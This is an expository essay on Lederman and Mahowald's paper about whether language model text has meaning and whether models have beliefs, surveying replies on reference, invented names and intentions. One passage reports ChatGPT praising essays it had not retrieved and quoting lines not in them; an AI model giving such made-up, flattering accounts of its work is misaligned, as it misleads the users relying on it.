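# Libraries or Librarians? Lederman and Mahowald on Whether Language Models Have Beliefs

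## What does it mean to call a language model a library?

A large language model is a computer program that generates text piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far. Developers train the program on an enormous body of human writing, and most then adjust it using people's ratings of its answers. The output reads so much like the writing of someone who knows things that users start talking about what a model thinks or wants. Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether such talk is ever literally true.

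In *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, published in *Transactions of the Association for Computational Linguistics* in September 2024, the philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald, both at the University of Texas at Austin, present the disagreement as a choice between two pictures. A library holds what other people wrote and can be very informative without believing anything, while a librarian has beliefs and answers from them. The first half of the paper defends the library picture against the objection that models write sentences nobody has written before. It starts with n-gram models, which pick each word by how often it follows the few words before it. The second half raises a problem they find harder, which is that a model can make up a name that seems to refer to something. This would be easy to explain if models had beliefs, desires and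 intentions. Interpretationists, who hold that a system has such states if and only if supposing so explains its behaviour well, may already think that models do.

Whether language models are conscious is a separate question. Lederman and Mahowald do not claim that models are conscious, and near the end of the paper they say they are sceptical of such claims.

Lederman and Mahowald ask whether language models have attitudes. Philosophers use this word for beliefs, desires and intentions, which are states directed at how things are or should be. We explain what people do by citing their attitudes (she crossed the road because she wanted coffee and believed the café was open), and we explain much of what animals do in the same way. If models have attitudes, we can explain their behaviour this way too. Anyone who says they have none therefore needs another explanation that is about as good.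 Lederman and Mahowald examine the library picture as a candidate.

### Cultural technology

The comparison of language models to libraries comes from Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at Berkeley who studies how children learn. In a 2022 column for the Association for Psychological Science, *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, Gopnik described a four-year-old who noticed the clock high on the campus bell tower and concluded that someone had put it there so that children couldn't break it. The language model GPT-3 gave the sensible answer that the clock was there to tell time. Gopnik argued that children build theories of the world and experiment to learn more, while models extract statistical patterns from what people have already written. Gopnik therefore classed models with writing, print, libraries and internet search as "cultural technologies", tools people use to pass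 information to other people. On this view, asking whether GPT-3 knows about the world is like asking whether the University of California's library is intelligent.

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik gave the idea its academic form in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*. They described models as powerful "imitation engines" and compared their attempts to discover new tools and causal structures with those of children. The clock story is only an illustration, and a dull answer from a 2022 model is poor evidence about later models. But calling models libraries doesn't depend on their answers being dull, since libraries contain plenty of surprising books.

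Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, coined the position's nickname, "Gopnikism", in late 2022 or early 2023, he thinks. His *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025) defines cultural technology more sharply. Every technology is cultural in the weak sense that people hand it down, but a specifically cultural technology changes how people hand things down, as printing and sound recording did.

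In the notebook *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), Shalizi compares a prompt to "searching over a library's contents" for similar passages and sampling from what follows them. Lederman and Mahowald mistakenly credit these words to the writer Ted Chiang. Chiang's *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web* (2023) instead compares a model to a Xerox machine at a German construction firm. When the firm copied a floor plan whose three rooms measured 14.13, 21.11 and 17.42 square metres, the copy labelled all three 14.13, because the machine saved space by storing a single image for labels that looked alike. Chiang suggests that a model likewise holds a compressed, approximate version of the Web, and that its fabricated answers, like those room labels, are perfectly legible but contain errors that only a check against the original reveals.

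Shalizi's comparison emphasises where a model's text comes from, whereas Chiang's emphasises what gets lost. Shalizi cautions that prompting is only "something like" a library search, because the model generates new text and lacks the capacity to memorise everything it was trained on. This is awkward for anyone who takes the comparison strictly, since a library lends only books that someone has already written.

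Later statements of the view have made more room for this. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, an article in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans (2025) compare models to markets and bureaucracies as well as libraries. A market price summarises facts scattered among thousands of buyers and sellers, none of whom knows them all, and they allow that such summaries go beyond what individual people know. Models likewise reorganise what people have written as well as making it available. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is indirectly drawing on letters by thousands of earlier applicants. In a workshop talk, *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) speaks of information retrieval "and synthesis". He says that models have learned the formulas in which people write, and that much of human culture is formulaic anyway.

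Gopnik defended this view in Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), when the economist Tyler Cowen objected that newer "reasoning" models prove theorems and solve economics problems he has just made up. She answered that the steps people take to solve problems are another pattern in the text, which a model can pick up and reproduce elsewhere.

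The reply has two problems. A legal code doesn't apply itself to new cases, and Cowen's point was that models do something like that. And if any reasoning a model writes counts as a pattern passed on, it is hard to see what a model could write that would count against the view. Gopnik does name a behavior that would. According to a John Templeton Foundation report of a talk, it is a system exploring the outside world by itself and changing what it thinks as a result.

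### Bibliotechnism

Lederman and Mahowald develop the position in their own way and so give it a new name, *bibliotechnism*, from the Greek words for "book" and "skill". A bibliotechnist holds two things:

- language models are cultural technologies;
- language models have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

Their argument relies mostly on the second, which they acknowledge "requires expanding Gopnik's position". Gopnik originally rejected the idea that models are intelligent agents like humans, and one can reject that while leaving open whether they have a few beliefs. Farrell and colleagues are similarly guarded in the *Science* article, writing that large models should not be viewed "primarily" as intelligent agents. Gopnik's test of independent exploration also differs from a test for beliefs, since a person who stopped exploring would keep the beliefs they already had.

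Shalizi writes in the 2025 essay that models "aren't agents with beliefs, desires and intentions", and that prompting one to be an agent only yields the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, call it a "category error" to treat large models as self-motivated agents in the making. So the second commitment is a view people actually hold, not one invented for the paper to attack. Shalizi holds it on the grounds that a model is a probability model of sequences of symbols. Lederman and Mahowald agree that models are, at bottom, statistical predictors, but they don't think this settles whether models have attitudes, just as a complete physical account of a human being wouldn't settle whether we do.

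As Lederman and Mahowald word it, the first commitment is also stricter than what Gopnik and her co-authors now say. Bibliotechnists hold that cultural technologies transmit existing information and aren't responsible for new ideas. A market price doesn't obviously fit that description. Someone could accept everything in the *Science* article and still object to the claim that cultural technologies "simply transmit" information.

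### Words, tokens and names

Lederman and Mahowald test bibliotechnism by asking what it implies about the meaning of model-generated text. They first need a few distinctions from the philosophy of language.

If you write "Shakespeare" on a blackboard five times, the board has five *tokens* of one word. A token is a particular written or spoken occurrence of a word or sentence. (Engineers also use "token" for the word fragments that a model processes, which are more safely called "model tokens".) Two tokens of the same word can have very different histories, and on the account that follows, a token's history helps decide whether it means anything.

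*Reference* is the relation between a name and the thing it names. Anything that refers has a meaning, but many meaningful expressions, such as "because," don't refer to anything. For simplicity, Lederman and Mahowald assume that only proper names refer.

The verb "refer" can apply to people or to words. "Marlowe was referring to Queen Elizabeth" describes something Marlowe did, while "This token of 'Shakespeare' refers to the poet" describes a written word. If models aren't agents, they never refer in the way Marlowe did, but the tokens they produce might still refer, as words on a page do. The paper's question is whether those tokens refer.

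Saul Kripke and several other philosophers developed a causal theory, from around 1970, that explains how we can refer to Shakespeare without having met him. Someone first gave him his name, in what these philosophers call a "baptism", and others picked the name up and passed it on. When we use the name, we refer to Shakespeare because a chain of earlier uses connects ours to that baptism. Even a schoolchild who has his birth date wrong is still wrong about him. On the usual version of the theory, starting a chain requires an intention to use the name for a particular thing, which becomes important when models invent names.

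### Basic and derivative meaning

Suppose a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald say that tokens like these, produced directly by an agent with attitudes, have *basic* meaning, and that the name among them has basic reference. The publisher then prints the book. The token of "Shakespeare" on page 13 of the 423rd copy also refers to the poet, though no one wrote or thought about that particular token. It has *derivative* meaning and reference, which it gets through a causal chain leading back to what the biographer wrote.

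This chain is different from Kripke's. The biographer gets the name from earlier speakers, as everybody does, but still produces basic meaning when writing it down. Derivative meaning enters only at the next step, when the biographer's token is copied. So getting its vocabulary from us does not by itself make a model's words derivative, since we got ours from other people too.

The copying doesn't need anyone's supervision either. If a page of the biography flies into a malfunctioning photocopier, which runs off copies by accident, the name on each copy still refers to Shakespeare and the sentences still mean what they meant in the book, even if nobody intended the copies or ever reads them. This example makes the library picture workable because it separates the meaning of a text from any intention by the machine or its operator. Chiang's Xerox machine presumably fits as well. The two stray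 labels reading "14.13" were copies of a label somebody had put on the plan, and they meant what that label meant, though they were false of the rooms they ended up in.

If bibliotechnism is true, a language model has no attitudes, so it isn't an agent in the relevant sense. Only agents produce tokens with basic meaning, so a model's text must have derivative meaning or none at all. The first commitment also supports this conclusion, since a model whose text had meaning of some other kind would be doing more than transmitting what people already knew, but the denial of attitudes is enough by itself. Those who prefer the looser, 2025 idea of a cultural technology must accept the same conclusion if they also deny that models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

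The step about agents is true by stipulation, as Lederman and Mahowald acknowledge. They define basic meaning so that only something with attitudes can produce it. We therefore can't find out whether a model has beliefs by checking its sentences for basic meaning, because we would need to know about the beliefs first. Calling meaning "basic" also doesn't imply that it is better. A photocopied sentence informs a reader about Shakespeare's birth as well as the manuscript does. Defining "basic" more broadly, so that any fluent user of words qualified, would change the vocabulary without helping to answer whether models have attitudes.

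The claim about inheritance isn't a matter of definition. Lederman and Mahowald propose that derivative meaning requires an "appropriate" causal connection to a token with basic meaning. They don't define "appropriate" in general, and they admit that the line between basic and derivative meaning is rough, promising only to stick to clear cases. Some causal connection clearly exists. Farrell and Shalizi cite 2023 work by Roger Grosse and colleagues that traces an output back to individual source documents, given access to the model and its training texts. It is harder to say whether the connection is appropriate, because a photocopy inherits both the words and their arrangement from the original, while a language model mostly puts the words in an order of its own.

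## Can a sentence nobody wrote inherit its meaning?

Lederman and Mahowald try to show that a sentence can have derivative meaning, as a photocopy does, even when it has no original. They start with programs simple enough that we can see where every word comes from, then work up to modern models.

### From copying to composing

A 1,000-gram model picks each word based on the 999 words before it. A passage that long almost never occurs twice in the training text, so usually only one word can follow it, and the model reproduces its source word for word. It therefore works like a photocopier, and its text means what the source meant.

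A unigram model (n = 1) ignores the preceding words. Running it is like drawing a word at random from a huge pile of text, copying it, putting it back and drawing again. Each word has the same sort of history as a photocopied one, so if the model prints "Shakespeare", that token refers to the poet.

Nearly all the strings the model prints are gibberish. Very occasionally it will print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", with a probability equal to the frequencies of the five words multiplied together. Lederman and Mahowald think that even then the sentence means nothing, although each word in it has a meaning. They compare the words to sand that the wind has blown into the shape of a sentence. The sentence lacks what they call "glue", because the way people combined these words in the data had no influence on how the model combined them.

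This is a judgement about a case, and some readers will feel that five English words in a sensible order are a meaningful sentence. But those readers should find it even easier to accept that a modern model's sentences are meaningful.

Bigram and trigram models (n = 2 and n = 3) copy short phrases fairly reliably. Suppose a bigram model prints "Shakespeare wrote plays". It printed "wrote" because that word often follows "Shakespeare", and "plays" because that word often follows "wrote". "Shakespeare" influenced "plays" only through the verb. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that some phrases from such models may be meaningful but that longer sentences probably aren't. They don't say how large n must be for longer sentences to be meaningful, and there is no obvious cutoff.

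To show how a new sentence can be meaningful, they describe a different kind of program. It uses a database to find the names in a sentence, then replaces each with a name chosen at random from those in its data. Given the sentence about Shakespeare's birth, it might print "Plato was born in 1564". Perhaps nobody has ever had this thought, and the date is about two thousand years too late, but the sentence seems perfectly meaningful.

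Lederman and Mahowald explain this by two causal routes. The first runs from earlier tokens that people wrote to the individual words in the output, as in the unigram model. The second runs from the input to the output's form, because the program reliably preserves the grammatical structure of any sentence it receives. The unigram model has nothing like this second route.

### What holds the words together

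A process is *causally sensitive* to a feature of its input if the output has that feature because the input does. Lederman and Mahowald offer a rough test in two parts:

- If the data had the feature, would the output reliably have it too?
- If the data lacked the feature, would the output reliably lack it?

Lederman and Mahowald treat passing the test as a good sign, but not as necessary or sufficient. The name-swapping program passes the test for grammatical structure. A unigram model fails the first part because it turns good English into word salad.

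Grammar, the obvious candidate for what binds a language model's words together, isn't enough. Lederman and Mahowald take an example from work by Kristina Gulordava and colleagues: "You apply the toy and serve fighter hair into the blackmail." You can get sentences like this by replacing the words of an ordinary sentence with others of the same grammatical category. The result is grammatical but meaningless, so a program that preserved only grammar could still produce nonsense.

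They propose *intelligibility* instead. A string is intelligible in English if someone could understand a token of it in line with the conventions of English, whether or not a particular reader does. Something can be intelligible without being meaningful. The sentence in the sand is intelligible because people understand other tokens of the same string, but on Lederman and Mahowald's view it has no meaning. Output can inherit meaning from the data through intelligibility only when it is intelligible because the data were.

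Modern models seem to pass this test. Nearly everything they write is intelligible, and a model trained on gibberish would write gibberish. So the words in a new sentence can inherit their meanings from tokens in the data, and the sentence can inherit the glue. Lederman and Mahowald don't insist on intelligibility in particular. A related property, such as the coherence of a whole discourse, can be substituted for it.

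False statements cause no difficulty for the account. "Shakespeare was born in 2023" is as easy to understand as a sentence giving the correct date, and a model that makes up facts still writes intelligible English. If a model answered questions about Shakespeare's birth with strings of nonsense, that would be some evidence against the account.

A model can produce meaningful sentences even though it works by calculating statistics. A photocopier responds to ink and has no mechanism for recognising words, but it still produces words when it copies them. Lederman and Mahowald also consider n-gram models that work with letters. A letter unigram prints letters at random, but a letter 10-gram might print real words quite reliably. Lederman and Mahowald would count those words as meaningful, even though the program only handles letters.

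### Three claims that can't all be true

Lederman and Mahowald's account is one answer to a puzzle that Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, state as three incompatible claims:

- What chatbots write is meaningful.
- Writing is meaningful only if its producer has communicative intentions, that is, intends to get something across to an audience.
- Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

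Each claim has some support. In 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg asked ChatGPT to help choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised essays whose text it had not retrieved and quoted lines that weren't in them. As Stone and Stojnić point out, we can call those statements false only if they mean something. The claim that meaning depends on intentions has had wide support among philosophers since Paul Grice's work in the 1950s. Training rewards a chatbot for text that human raters prefer, rather than for getting a particular point across. Some philosophers credit chatbots with communicative intentions, but the papers discussed here mostly dispute the other two claims.

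Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reject the claim that chatbot text is meaningful. They start with an example of ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and naturally assumes she means that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to agree that what Sita said is false. If so, her word "bat" meant the animal because she intended it to, even though her listeners had a more sensible interpretation. A model has no such intention, so when it prints "bat", nothing determines which meaning the word has.

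Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this to words that aren't ambiguous. Any string could mean anything in some possible language, so a speaker has to pick out one set of conventions, as people do when they use "boot" in the British or the Canadian way. A child can do this through implicit intentions, without conscious thought, but they argue that models lack even those intentions.

Part of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case depends on how text is prepared for a model. Another program first cuts the text into model tokens, which are common sequences of characters that may or may not mean anything by themselves, and gives each one a number. "Bat" gets the same number in a text about caves as in a text about cricket. From this they infer that the model also represents "bat" with the same vector, or list of numbers, in both texts, and so the vector can't separate the two meanings.

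That is true only at the start. A transformer, the design behind current language models, begins with a fixed vector for each model token. Layer by layer, it then adjusts that vector using the vectors of the surrounding text, so "bat" near "cave" gets a different vector from "bat" near "wicket". Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, cite a 2019 study of the language model BERT by Andy Coenen and colleagues, in which the vectors for an ambiguous word formed separate clusters for its different senses. BERT is an old model that fills in blanks and doesn't write continuous prose, but later transformers also build vectors that depend on context. Model tokens are often only fragments of words, but that isn't decisive either if Lederman and Mahowald are right about the letter 10-gram.

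Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still say that separate clusters show only that a model distinguishes two uses of "bat", not that either cluster has anything to do with animals. But this is their general point that marks and vectors admit many interpretations, which no longer depends on how models cut up text. They also have to account for photocopies. If Sita had written her sentence down, a photocopy would be about the animal because of where the word came from, without anyone forming a new intention. A model that prints "bat" because people use the word that way when writing about caves has a similar connection to their usage.

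Ambiguous sentence structure is harder for Lederman and Mahowald to explain. Another of Hattiangadi and Schoubye's examples is "Frank hit the boy with the briefcase", where either Frank or the boy may have the briefcase. A photocopy of the sentence inherits whichever reading the writer intended, but a new sentence has no writer. Both readings are intelligible, and the histories of the words don't determine which is correct. Sometimes the surrounding text will make one reading clear. Where it doesn't, Lederman and Mahowald could say that the sentence has two possible meanings and that nothing determines which is the right one. That would be a real concession, but it wouldn't make the sentence meaningless.

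Hattiangadi and Schoubye also reply directly to Lederman and Mahowald, accepting that photocopies are meaningful but denying that models preserve meaning in the same way. They describe a community that writes exactly the strings English speakers write but means very different things by them, in a language called English\*. A model trained on English\* would find the same statistical patterns as one trained on English and print the same text. They conclude that models are sensitive to those patterns and not to intelligibility.

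The trouble with this example is that it changes what the data mean without making them less intelligible, since the people who use English\* understand it perfectly well. A photocopier would also produce identical pages from English and English\* originals, and we would say that the copies meant different things because the originals did. If the objection worked, it would apply to photocopiers too.

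They also pose a dilemma. If a string is intelligible whenever someone could find a meaning in it, then intelligibility shows only that readers can pretend a competent speaker produced it, which gives it what they call "ersatz" meaning. If understanding a text instead requires grasping what its producer meant, nobody can understand a model's text at all. Lederman and Mahowald don't have to accept either option. They define intelligibility by the conventions of English and never say that it gives a string meaning by itself, so they can call the sentence in the sand intelligible and meaningless.

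### Meaning by convention

Stone and Stojnić deny that meaning requires communicative intentions, whether the speaker is a person or a chatbot. Suppose a quiz contestant means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but accidentally says "rats" instead of "cats". The contestant loses the point because the sentence was false. "Rats" has its conventional meaning whenever someone produces the word, even if they never intended to say anything about rats.

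On Stone and Stojnić's account, a process in the speaker's head determines which word she has used. They draw on psychological models of speech in which the mind selects entries from a kind of mental dictionary. The process is automatic and sometimes selects the wrong entry. Each entry also has a history that runs back through other speakers to whoever coined the word. Sita selected the animal word, so her sentence is false on this account too. Her case can't show whether intention or selection settled the meaning, because she selected the word she intended. In the quiz the two differ and selection determines the meaning, which is good evidence that Hattiangadi and Schoubye require too much of speakers.

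Stone and Stojnić argue that models select words too, using vectors that depend on context, and that these words trace back to the human usage in the training data. By contrast, a wave that leaves marks on a beach doesn't select them. It is enough that models produce text that conforms to our conventions, even if they don't take part in those conventions as we do, just as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

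They think conventions also settle much of what philosophers usually leave to the speaker's intentions, such as what a pronoun refers to. In "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", people hear an unstressed "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though Thatcher is the obvious candidate. Stone and Stojnić take this as evidence of a rule of English that a speaker's intentions can't override. If they are right, a chatbot's pronouns can refer even if the chatbot intends nothing.

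They list Lederman and Mahowald among those who defend the meaningfulness of chatbot text by radically revising the theory of meaning, but Lederman and Mahowald say their defense requires no revision. For ordinary text, Lederman and Mahowald are right. Any theory of meaning has to allow for accidental photocopies, and they keep the standard account of how people use names, including the role of intentions. Their idea that a new sentence can inherit its glue adds to standard theories without requiring anyone to abandon one. Stone and Stojnić propose a larger change, since they reject the orthodox view that a speaker's intentions determine which word the speaker has used.

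Their description is more accurate when a model invents a name. Lederman and Mahowald themselves say that if models have no attitudes, we must either significantly change our theory of meaning or deny that such names mean anything.

### Borrowing a name

Other philosophers ask whether a model can pick up an existing name from us as we pick up names from each other. Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a logic student, Luke, who has read only one sentence about the mathematician Peano, which wrongly credits him with Gödel's proof that arithmetic is incomplete. Luke texts this claim to a friend. As the causal theory predicts, his message is still about Peano, because of the name's history in Luke's speech community. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that the text a model learns from has the same kind of history. They don't conclude that models' words refer, because that depends on whether models belong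 to our speech community, and belonging may require a minimal, implicit intention to use words as others do.

In *Language Models and Externalism* (2025), Ostertag replies that a word's history alone can't determine what it refers to. Whenever people have used "water" in the presence of H2O, oxygen has been present too, as part of it, so the word's history doesn't explain why it refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Ostertag accepts that a model's text could refer if the model had the right intentions, or if passing on a name didn't require deferring to other people's usage, but has doubts about both.

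This is less of a problem for Lederman and Mahowald, who don't try to derive reference from history alone. On their account, people settled what "water" refers to, using whatever attitudes that required, and later copies inherit that reference. For example, "water" in a photocopied recipe still refers to water rather than oxygen.

Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that causal histories work, at best, for names and for words like "water". "Democracy" and "love" don't lead back to an object that someone once named, and what "here" or "us" refers to depends on who is speaking and where. As internalists, they hold that meaning depends on the speaker's mind. They mainly criticize Mandelkern and Linzen but extend the objection to Lederman and Mahowald, where it fits less well. A photocopied "democracy" means whatever the original meant, even if its history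 doesn't lead back to an object. "Here" supports their objection better, because in a photocopied diary it refers to the place where the diarist was writing, but when a model puts "here" into a new sentence, there may be no such place for it to refer to.

Koch and Green disagree about how much intention it takes to borrow a name. Kripke wrote that the borrower must intend to use the name with the same reference as the person they got it from. If you hear "Napoleon" and give the name to your pet aardvark, you haven't borrowed it. In *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, Koch distinguishes two readings of this condition. The demanding reading requires an explicit intention to use the name as others do, while the lenient one requires only that you have no intention of using it differently. A model without mental states doesn't meet the demanding condition but automatically meets the lenient one. Koch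 argues that names in model text refer even if models have no mental states.

Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, finds the lenient reading too weak. If someone used the name "Barack Obama" several times and then told us they had not intended to refer to anyone, we would start to doubt that they had been talking about him. Green would require speakers to intend, at least implicitly, to use the name as others do.

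That could leave the names in model text in doubt again, so Green offers a simpler argument that doesn't rely on borrowing. It uses what J. L. Austin called a "phatic act", uttering words as words of a particular language, in keeping with its grammar. You can do this without knowing what the words mean. Someone who says "Mbwa anabweka", knowing only that it is a Swahili noun followed by a verb, has still produced a sentence meaning that the dog barks. Dust that happened to settle in the same shape would not be a sentence. Models are sensitive to grammar, so Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words keep their usual meanings.

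Green's argument has the advantage of covering every kind of word. But it relies on sensitivity to grammar, which Lederman and Mahowald showed isn't enough to give whole sentences meaning. It may explain why "hair" and "blackmail" keep their meanings in model text, but it can't explain why most of a model's sentences make sense while the one about serving fighter hair into the blackmail doesn't.

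## Can a model give something a new name?

When a language model prints "Shakespeare", the name refers to the poet because people used it for him first. That doesn't explain how a name the model has just made up could refer to anything. Lederman and Mahowald call this the *novel reference problem*, and they think bibliotechnists will find it harder to deal with than new sentences.

### Two naming tasks

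Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4, which then powered ChatGPT, to pick a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them without revealing who it was. GPT-4 wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century and wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy. Starlight played a critical role in the Revolution, joined in the work of the Committee of Public Safety, became increasingly paranoid, and was arrested and executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. Lederman and Mahowald think the name plausibly refers to Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, and they count the task as a success only if the training data contain no such use.

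In the other task, a model makes a new picture out of text characters, names parts of it and then describes the picture using those names. This example is stronger because no one can have referred to those parts before the model drew them. People have been writing about Robespierre for more than two centuries, so the training data are full of tokens that refer to him, though under his own name.

The evidence is limited. Lederman and Mahowald report one GPT-4 output for the guessing game and none for the drawing. They expect models to manage the drawing because Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues (2023) had shown that GPT-4 could produce and manipulate parts of pictures made with code, and Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick (2022) had shown that models could handle unfamiliar arrangements of directions and colours. In a February 2024 version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald say they present no experiments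 and rely on anecdotes. There seems to have been no systematic test since.

Current models can surely produce text of both kinds, but the missing test could still show whether GPT-4 had picked a particular person, which a single output can't. It could have started describing a French revolutionary without having settled on one. A researcher could stop the text at several points, ask many times at each one who Marion Starlight is, and see whether the answers agree. If they varied between Robespierre and Danton halfway through, it would be hard to argue that the earlier tokens had referred to Robespierre.

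### The problem as an argument

We can set out the problem like this:

1. Some names that models invent refer to things.
2. If bibliotechnism is true, a name in a model's text refers only if it gets its reference from people.
3. An invented name can't get its reference from earlier tokens of the same name, because no one has used it for that thing.
4. It can't get its reference from the people who trained the model, built it, prompted it or read its output.
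5. It has no other way of getting its reference from people.

If all five premises are true, bibliotechnism is false. But Lederman and Mahowald call the problem a serious challenge rather than a refutation, and they describe the people in premise 4 as the "salient" possibilities, which leaves room for others.

### Trainers and builders

Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) think feedback from human raters can connect a model's words with the world. If raters reward true answers, the model has to meet a standard about how things are, not just about which word comes next.

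Lederman and Mahowald reply that models without this feedback also write text that seems meaningful. They conjecture that such models could do the naming tasks well enough for the names they introduce to have as good a claim to refer as those introduced by models with the feedback. An experiment could test this, but they don't report one.

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, sides with them. Without any extra training, GPT-3 did better than earlier models on a range of language tasks, even when those models had been given extra training. Grindrod therefore thinks it would be odd if such a marginal procedure made the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing. Developers now put far more into this later training, so "marginal" may be out of date, but the objection requires only that a model can do the task without it.

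A new name might also get its reference from the intentions of the people who built the model. A very precise thermometer can display a temperature that nobody has ever thought about. The number still refers to that temperature because the maker intended each number on the display to refer to the matching temperature. Perhaps the makers of a chatbot have a similarly general intention that covers any name it comes up with.

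Lederman and Mahowald object to this by imagining two teams that build the same model. Team A wants it to calculate how probable sentences are, for use in another program, while Team B wants a chatbot. If the makers' intentions determined what a name refers to, "Marion Starlight" would refer to someone in Team B's output but to no one in identical output from Team A's model. The objection rests entirely on their intuition that this would be odd.

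The philosopher Samuel Wheeler probably wouldn't share it. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler argues that model text can be true or false because designers built the models to give true and relevant answers. A thermostat displays a truth in the same way when it shows the right temperature. Wheeler also holds that if an exact duplicate of a model came into existence by accident, with no training on human writing, its output wouldn't be true. Anyone who agrees with this should be able to accept different verdicts on Team A and Team B.

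Wheeler discusses only names that already have bearers, such as Einstein and Tom Jones. Part of his account carries over to invented names, since designers presumably want a chatbot to comply when someone asks for true facts under a false name. But his main example doesn't carry over. He shares a first name and an email account with his son, and the bank sends automated messages addressed to "SAMUEL". Some of these refer to the father because he meant himself when he filled in the bank's form, but nobody filled in a form for Marion Starlight.

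The thermometer doesn't need a form because its sensor connects it to one temperature rather than another. A general intention for a chatbot's names to refer doesn't determine whether a name refers to Robespierre or Danton, so something else must.

### Users and readers

The user is a better candidate, because the user asked for a new name. Perhaps the user intends whatever name the model produces to refer to the person whom the surrounding text best describes. Lederman and Mahowald don't deny that this might work for ordinary conversations, but they object that it fails when there is no user. Suppose that a unigram model, which strings words together at random, supplies the prompts and by luck prints the instructions for the guessing game. If the language model then produced the same text about Marion Starlight, they say, it still seems to them that the name would refer to Robespierre.

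This intuition is shakier than the one about the two teams, and Lederman and Mahowald's own account of meaning gives us a reason to doubt it. On that account, a sentence that a unigram model prints by luck means nothing, so the random prompt isn't a request for anything. But we knew only from the request that Marion Starlight was a real person under a false name. Without it, the same text could be the opening of a historical novel.

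Lederman and Mahowald could answer that the model processes the lucky prompt exactly as it would a real one, so facts about Robespierre shape the text in both cases. But facts about Robespierre can also shape a character in a novel without the character's name referring to him.

The remaining possibility is that readers give the name its meaning. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), the philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that what a token means depends on how people would interpret it. Lederman and Mahowald consider this the most promising option for bibliotechnists who want invented names to refer. A crude version fails because "Shakespeare was born in 1564" looks the same to a reader whether a holidaymaker wrote it in the sand or the wind happened to form it, yet only the holidaymaker's sentence seems to mean anything.

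Cappelen and Dever's version is more careful. It favours the interpretation that would give the reader the most knowledge, and we can't learn about Shakespeare from the wind because it writes at random. Their version also sensibly takes "Marion Starlight" to refer to Robespierre, since we learn a good deal that is true by reading the name that way. Taking it to refer to Danton would give us a false account of his death, because he was guillotined months before the Thermidorian Reaction.

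Lederman and Mahowald's counterexample is a frog whose species has evolved to croak only on nights before rain. To English speakers, the croak sounds like "rain". We could learn about tomorrow's weather from the croak, so the theory seems to imply that it means rain as the English word does, but intuitively it doesn't.

Most people would probably agree about the frog, but a bibliotechnist can accommodate it. The croak can mean rain in the way that smoke means fire, which Paul Grice called natural meaning and which has nothing to do with language. To rule out linguistic meaning, we could require, as Lederman and Mahowald's own theory does, that the token come from a process causally sensitive to the intelligibility of human text. Language models meet this condition, but the wind and the frog don't. Lederman and Mahowald say they have shown only that the reader-based approach needs more work,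 not that it is unworkable, and adding this condition may be part of that work.

They also consider trainers, builders and users separately, and for each group they describe a case where that group can't be the source of the name's reference but the name still seems to refer. A bibliotechnist can reply that different names get their reference from different people. In an ordinary chat it might come from the user, and in an automated report from the company that set the system up. To refute this mixed view, we would need a single case that involves none of these people. In such a case, a model with no human feedback, built only to score sentences, would receive a random prompt and produce a text that no one will ever read. It is much less obvious that "Marion Starlight" would refer to anybody there.

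### Accounts of names we already have

Other philosophers have argued, without appealing to a model's intentions, that its words can refer, but they mostly discuss existing names. In *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?*, Koch replies to Green's criticisms of his causal account. He allows a baptism to work by describing a thing as well as by pointing at it. He argues that people need an intention to keep using a name as others do because they could stop, whereas a model's developers built it to carry on the naming practices in its training data, and it can't intend to do anything else. This reasonably explains how "Robespierre" keeps its reference in a chatbot's answer, but not how "Marion Starlight" could refer, because the model had no earlier practice to carry on.

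Jessica Pepp, a philosopher at Uppsala University, uses David Kaplan's distinction between two views of meaning. On a "subjectivist" view, words get their meaning from the beliefs and intentions of whoever produces them, and on a "consumerist" view they get it from the language itself. In the talk *Is LLM Meaning an Illusion?*, Pepp argues that human meaning is of both kinds, while the meaning of model text is entirely consumerist. Invented names, which her summary of the talk doesn't mention, are an awkward case for her view because English had no meaning for "Marion Starlight" when GPT-4 printed it.

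Pepp has an unusual view of names in general. Devitt (2025), in *The Semantic Reference of Proper Names*, counts her among the followers of Keith Donnellan who deny that a name refers by tracing back to its introduction. If they are right, the first use of a name matters less than the causal theory suggests. But philosophers in this tradition usually explain reference by what the speaker has in mind, and bibliotechnists can't explain a model's use of a name that way.

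Grindrod comes closest to addressing the problem. He borrows from Gareth Evans the idea of a naming practice, a body of information that a community associates with a name. *Producers* deal directly with the thing named and can add to the information, while *consumers* use the name by drawing on what producers have supplied. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that models are consumers too, because they have stored the information associated with our names and can use it flexibly, but that unlike people they are never producers. He also thinks that models' words can have non-derivative meaning even if models have no attitudes. Lederman and Mahowald's definitions don't allow this.

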